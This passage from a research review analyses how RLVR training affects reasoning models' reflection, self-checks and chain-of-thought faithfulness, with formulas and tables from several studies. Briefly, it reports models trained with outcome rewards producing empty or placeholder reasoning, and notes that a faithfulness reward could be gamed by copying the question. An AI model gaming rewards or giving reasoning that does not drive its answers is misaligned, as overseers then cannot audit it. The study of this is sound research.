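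The early rise has other possible causes. A base model may fail only because it doesn't finish its answer or follow the format, and learning to do these things would raise pass@1024 without any new way of reasoning. The token limit also grew during this period, so some solutions may have fit within it for the first time.

Lucky guesses are another problem with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. If the curve comes from AIME problems, reading some of the successful solutions would help separate reasoning from luck.

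The model may have kept learning to solve new problems while pass@1024 stayed flat, if it also lost the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found this pattern by tracking individual problems with 256 attempts each. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the gains didn't show in the total. When training used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

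*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems most at risk are those a base model solves only occasionally. The limited number of samples drawn for such a problem may include no correct answer to reinforce, but training still makes the model's more common wrong answers more likely.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted reasoning errors in maths problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. At 13 points during the model's training, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the variation was smaller than the uncertainty. They conclude that training made the model more likely to use its best reasoning but did not improve its internal representation of errors. A trillion-parameter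 model may behave differently. A similar test at several points in Ring-Zero's training could show whether it became better at recognizing mistakes or only wrote more checks.

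## Whether learned reflection changes the answer

Reflection can correct a wrong answer, change a right one to a wrong one, or leave the answer unchanged. Some researchers have distinguished these outcomes by comparing models' answers before and after reflection. Others have removed the reflection to see whether accuracy falls.

### Oops moments

Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, reproduced zero RL with DAPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and examined the model's responses during training. Some contained an aha moment, in which the model pauses and corrects an earlier error. Others contained what the team calls an "Oops moment", in which the model reaches the right answer or line of reasoning, reflects on it needlessly and changes it to a wrong one. In one example, the model has a valid result, writes "Wait, let me double check...", adds a mistaken requirement about "non-isomorphic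 cycle graphs" and ends on the wrong answer, 15.

Yang (2026) reports in *FIPO*, a Peking University talk on related work, that aha moments occurred in about 1% of responses and oops moments in nearly 3%. If every aha moment corrected a wrong answer and every oops moment made a right answer wrong, reflection lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

That estimate is rough. The definition of an Oops moment includes responses that had only found the right approach, and some of those might have gone wrong anyway. The labels also came from language models, and when an event occurs in 1% or 3% of responses, mislabeling even 2% of responses could create much of the difference. The rates cover the whole run, so we can't tell from them whether Oops moments became rarer during training.

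An outcome reward should eventually make reflections that turn a correct answer into a wrong one rarer, because a response that stops at the correct answer scores higher. But the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. A response that abandons a correct answer earns nothing, so the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including the correct derivation before the "wait". An "aha" response, which corrects its own mistake, earns full reward, so the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

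### When reflection pays

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's first answers are right. Reflection then repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,s$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below $r/(r+s)$. The table applies the formula to 1,000 questions.

| First answers right | Repair rate | Spoiling rate | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change (points) |
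|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 50 | 10 | +4.0 |
| 70% | 10% | 2% | 30 | 14 | +1.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 10 | 18 | −0.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 10 | 4.5 | +0.55 |

With the rates in the first three rows, the break-even point is 83%. Once a model's accuracy before reflection passes that point, reflecting will lower its accuracy even if it checks its work as well as before, unless it also learns to leave right answers alone.

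Two studies provide real values. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each question, then answer it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The model's repair and spoiling rates can be calculated from the study's counts of changed answers. *AhaPro* (2026) gave recent models 400 rebus puzzles, which suggest a word or phrase through pictures or the arrangement of letters, and compared the first and last answers in each chain of thought.

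| Model and task | First answer right (%) | Repair rate (%) | Spoiling rate (%) | Final answer right (%) | Break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 40.6 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.7 | 7.2 | 62.0 | 10.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rebuses | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, rebuses | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 19.4 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, rebuses | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 | 49 |
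| Kimi K3, rebuses | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 | 69 |

On maths, the cue spoiled right answers at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Luck doesn't explain the gain, since a fresh attempt would have the same accuracy on average, but a second chance to finish or format the answer might explain part of it. On crosswords, the cue spoiled 62% of the right answers, but accuracy still rose slightly because there were so few of them.

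GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired wrong answers at almost the same rate, but reflection added 11.4 points for one and 2.8 for the other. Most of that difference comes from where they started. The net gain is therefore a poor measure of how well a model checks its work. (GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect record on right answers also rests on at most 18 puzzles.)

The first-answer accuracy in Qwen Pilot's run is unknown. If it was 50%, the rates in the talk would mean that the model corrected 2% of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

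### Checks after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied this before-and-after comparison to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 responses from each model on five maths benchmarks, and a language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first marked line as reflection. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of the marks.

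Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These finished models gained from reflection, unlike the model in Qwen Pilot's training run. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, but under the formula, they should do the opposite.

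The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Another experiment in the paper gives a better idea of the repair rate. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the first candidate answer and stopped Qwen3-8B there. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If 80.9% is the accuracy of the first answers, then later reflection repaired at least a fifth of the wrong ones. The true rate could be lower, because the classifier may sometimes have stopped the model before it had given an answer.

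Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while reflection's contribution grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They conclude that this training mainly improves the first attempt rather than the reflection after it.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is doubtful. As first answers improve, fewer wrong ones remain to repair, and those are probably harder, so reflection's contribution can stay flat even if the model gets better at checking. For example, if the smaller model's first answers went from 50% right to 57.7%, reflection went from adding 2.0 points to adding 2.1, and it spoiled almost no right answers, then the share of wrong first answers it repaired would have risen from 4% to 5%.

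Reflection was more useful as training text. Kang and colleagues cut long solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each version. Each of the six datasets had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer questions. Training on the longest version raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on the shortest, and better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The researchers suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several routes to the same solution.

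Training on examples of successful correction worked no better than training on examples of confirmation. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that repaired a mistake from 0% to 100% and found no clear trend in accuracy or in the chance of fixing a wrong answer. SRPO's supervised stage also used examples of correction, but added written critiques.

Models may also get worse at correcting errors over repeated attempts. *FoE* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's reflection removed very few of the errors in its reasoning. When the researchers inserted a prompt to tell the model there was an error, it corrected the error more often in its first solution than in later ones, where it mostly refused or made what the paper calls a "fake correction".

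### Suppressing checks within a solution

A model can also check a step long before it has an answer, and Kang and colleagues' method doesn't count those checks. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in the responses of four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up a third of all steps. They were either rethinks, which change the approach, or rechecks, which test a result the model already has. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed that result.

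They then tried to remove the unnecessary rechecks. When a classifier detects a sentence that starts a recheck, the program looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 labelled ones. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, it inserts "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." It does not suppress rethinks. The table compares this selective method with suppressing every detected recheck.

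| Model | Accuracy: normal (%) | All rechecks suppressed (%) | Selective (%) | Tokens saved: all | Tokens saved: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 12.7% | 8.9% |

Suppressing all rechecks lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the minority that found errors did matter. The selective method kept most of the token savings and lost little or no accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, this method saves up to 20.3% of tokens, but in the results that figure is for full suppression on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8% on any benchmark.

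Long and colleagues call a recheck unnecessary if it changes nothing. That standard is strict, because a check that confirms an answer can still provide information. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its check approves 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. An answer that passes the check is right about 90% of the time, so passing is a reason to trust the answer more, even though the check didn't change it. DeepSeekMath-V2 used confirmations this way when it accepted a proof that had passed 64 checks.

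An outcome reward does not increase with that extra confidence, because the answer stays the same, but a reward for correct verdicts does. Chen and colleagues' verdict training also shortened responses considerably.

### Comparing responses with and without reflection

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, from a Sea AI Lab group, examines reflection in R1-Zero itself in an appendix. The group chose MATH questions on which at least one of eight responses contained reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. The paper concludes that reflection does not necessarily imply higher accuracy.

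That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that reflection was useless. The reflective responses were more accurate in slightly more than half of the comparisons. Questions that R1-Zero always solves would also count as "no more accurate", since both groups score 100%. The paper plots the differences without giving their average, and many are probably noisy. If 10 of the 100 responses contain reflection and half of all responses are right, the difference has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

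Comparing answers to the same question removes the confounding by difficulty, which can be large. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, a small Qwen model solved 14.4% of maths problems when its reasoning visibly changed course and 32.7% when it didn't. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature reduced the gap from 18.3 points to 8.3.

Some confounding remains even then, because a model has more reason to change course when its response has already gone wrong. In the same study, spontaneous changes of course were associated with lower accuracy, while an intervention that asked the model to reconsider raised it. The two kinds of reconsideration may differ in quality, but the contrast is a good reason not to conclude from a negative correlation that changing course is harmful.

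### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, intervened on the whole chain of thought and not just its reflective parts. Their measure of causal importance, CIR, tests whether the model needs its reasoning. A program cuts the chain off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forces an answer, and records $p_k$, the probability of the answer the model originally gave. Then

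$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (here, the chances of giving or not giving that answer). A CIR near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The program deletes any statement of the answer, and GPT-4o-mini infers an answer from the rest, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The researchers acknowledge that this is lenient, because reasoning can score 1 with steps missing. Under the printed formula, two replies of "no answer found" would also count as agreement.

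An instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, direct answering was 5.3 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning was 18 points better. The outcome reward had evidently left the chain of thought empty on tasks where the model didn't need it. A small Llama model trained on one number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

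Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning was effective. Yu and colleagues tried it on eight tasks where the model produced almost no useful reasoning, using solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers. The table also includes the hardest MATH problems, where the outcome reward alone was enough.

| Training | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, outcome reward only | about 0.1 → 0.05 | about 0.2 → below 0.1 | ends near 0.3 |
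| Eight tasks, after 64 or 512 worked solutions | ends near 0.4 | ends at 0.65–0.75 | ends at roughly 0.5–0.63 |
| Hardest MATH problems, outcome reward only | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.56 |

They also added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. Each auxiliary reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could easily raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved on a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question. These rewards made the reasoning easier to audit, which is a reasonable goal even without better answers.

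Neither reward is well suited to teaching a model to check its work. SR doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a clearly explained wrong answer gets as much reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. CIR can penalize sound checks. Suppose a model solves a problem in 600 tokens, and the probability of its answer jumps from 5% to 95% at the end. With base-2 logarithms, CIR is about 0.71. If the model then uses 400 more tokens to confirm the answer, those tokens add almost nothing to the sum but still count in the average, so CIR falls to 0.43.

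Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of the outcome reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Simple arithmetic supports this view when the quality of the reasoning affects the answer. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%, and a group contains equal amounts of each, the sound responses get an average advantage of about +0.6 and the unsound ones about −0.6. If both kinds lead to a right answer equally often, the average advantage is zero for both. That could be why the results for the hardest MATH problems and the puzzles were so different. It also means that an outcome reward encourages checking only to the extent that checking changes answers.

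The effects of training may also depend on a small fraction of the tokens. In the experiments Yang describes, researchers let a base model write a solution but replaced 1–4% of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which was enough to match or exceed the trained model's performance. Replacing about 5–10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. Yang doesn't say in the talk how many of these tokens begin a check.

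### When search by reflection should help

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, derive conditions under which reflecting on failed attempts beats starting over. They treat a solution as having up to $n$ steps, with at most $W$ options at each. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution in 1.2% of attempts, so it needs about 87 independent attempts on average. A 40-step solution takes about 7,500.

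With reflection, the model keeps its failed attempts in view, and after each one it marks a step as wrong. Every mark lowers that step's logit, the score that determines its probability, by an amount $\eta$. If the model marks the earliest wrong step, it discourages every continuation of that step at once. The number of attempts it needs is then at most about

$$T \approx nW\left(m_r + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\right) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}$$

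Here $p_r$ is the probability that reflection finds the earliest wrong step after that step has appeared in $m_r$ failed attempts. The base model takes a correct next step with probability at least $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The formula omits constants and further logarithmic factors. Because $n$ is a multiplier rather than an exponent, difficulty grows much more slowly with problem length.

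The advantage disappears if reflection finds only late errors, such as arithmetic slips, and misses early ones, such as a wrong plan. If the model ignores mistakes in the first half of an $n$-step solution until it has eliminated all those in the second half, its chance of choosing the right first step stays the same for $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is about a million for a 40-step problem. Wolf and colleagues also prove that encouraging steps the model believes are right can make a correct solution less likely when the model is mistaken.

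They connect this to reinforcement learning through a simplified model in which training adds one attempt at a time. If reflection is right with probability $p_r$, the best update is $\eta = \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$. At 80% reliability, each mark against a step makes it a quarter as likely relative to its alternatives. This describes what an ideal learner would do, not what GRPO does.

Wolf and colleagues ran small tests of the theory. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could often find the earliest planted error in arithmetic and simple equations, though it sometimes pointed to a later step. They also estimated how likely a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was to solve AIME 2025 problems before and after each self-correction. In successful responses, most corrections changed the odds little, some lowered them, and a few raised them greatly.

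The theory makes two assumptions that real models violate. It assumes that the search ends as soon as it reaches a correct solution, so the spoiling rate is zero and Oops moments can't happen. It also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models do return to such steps, sometimes in loops, and they attribute many of the failed responses to this.
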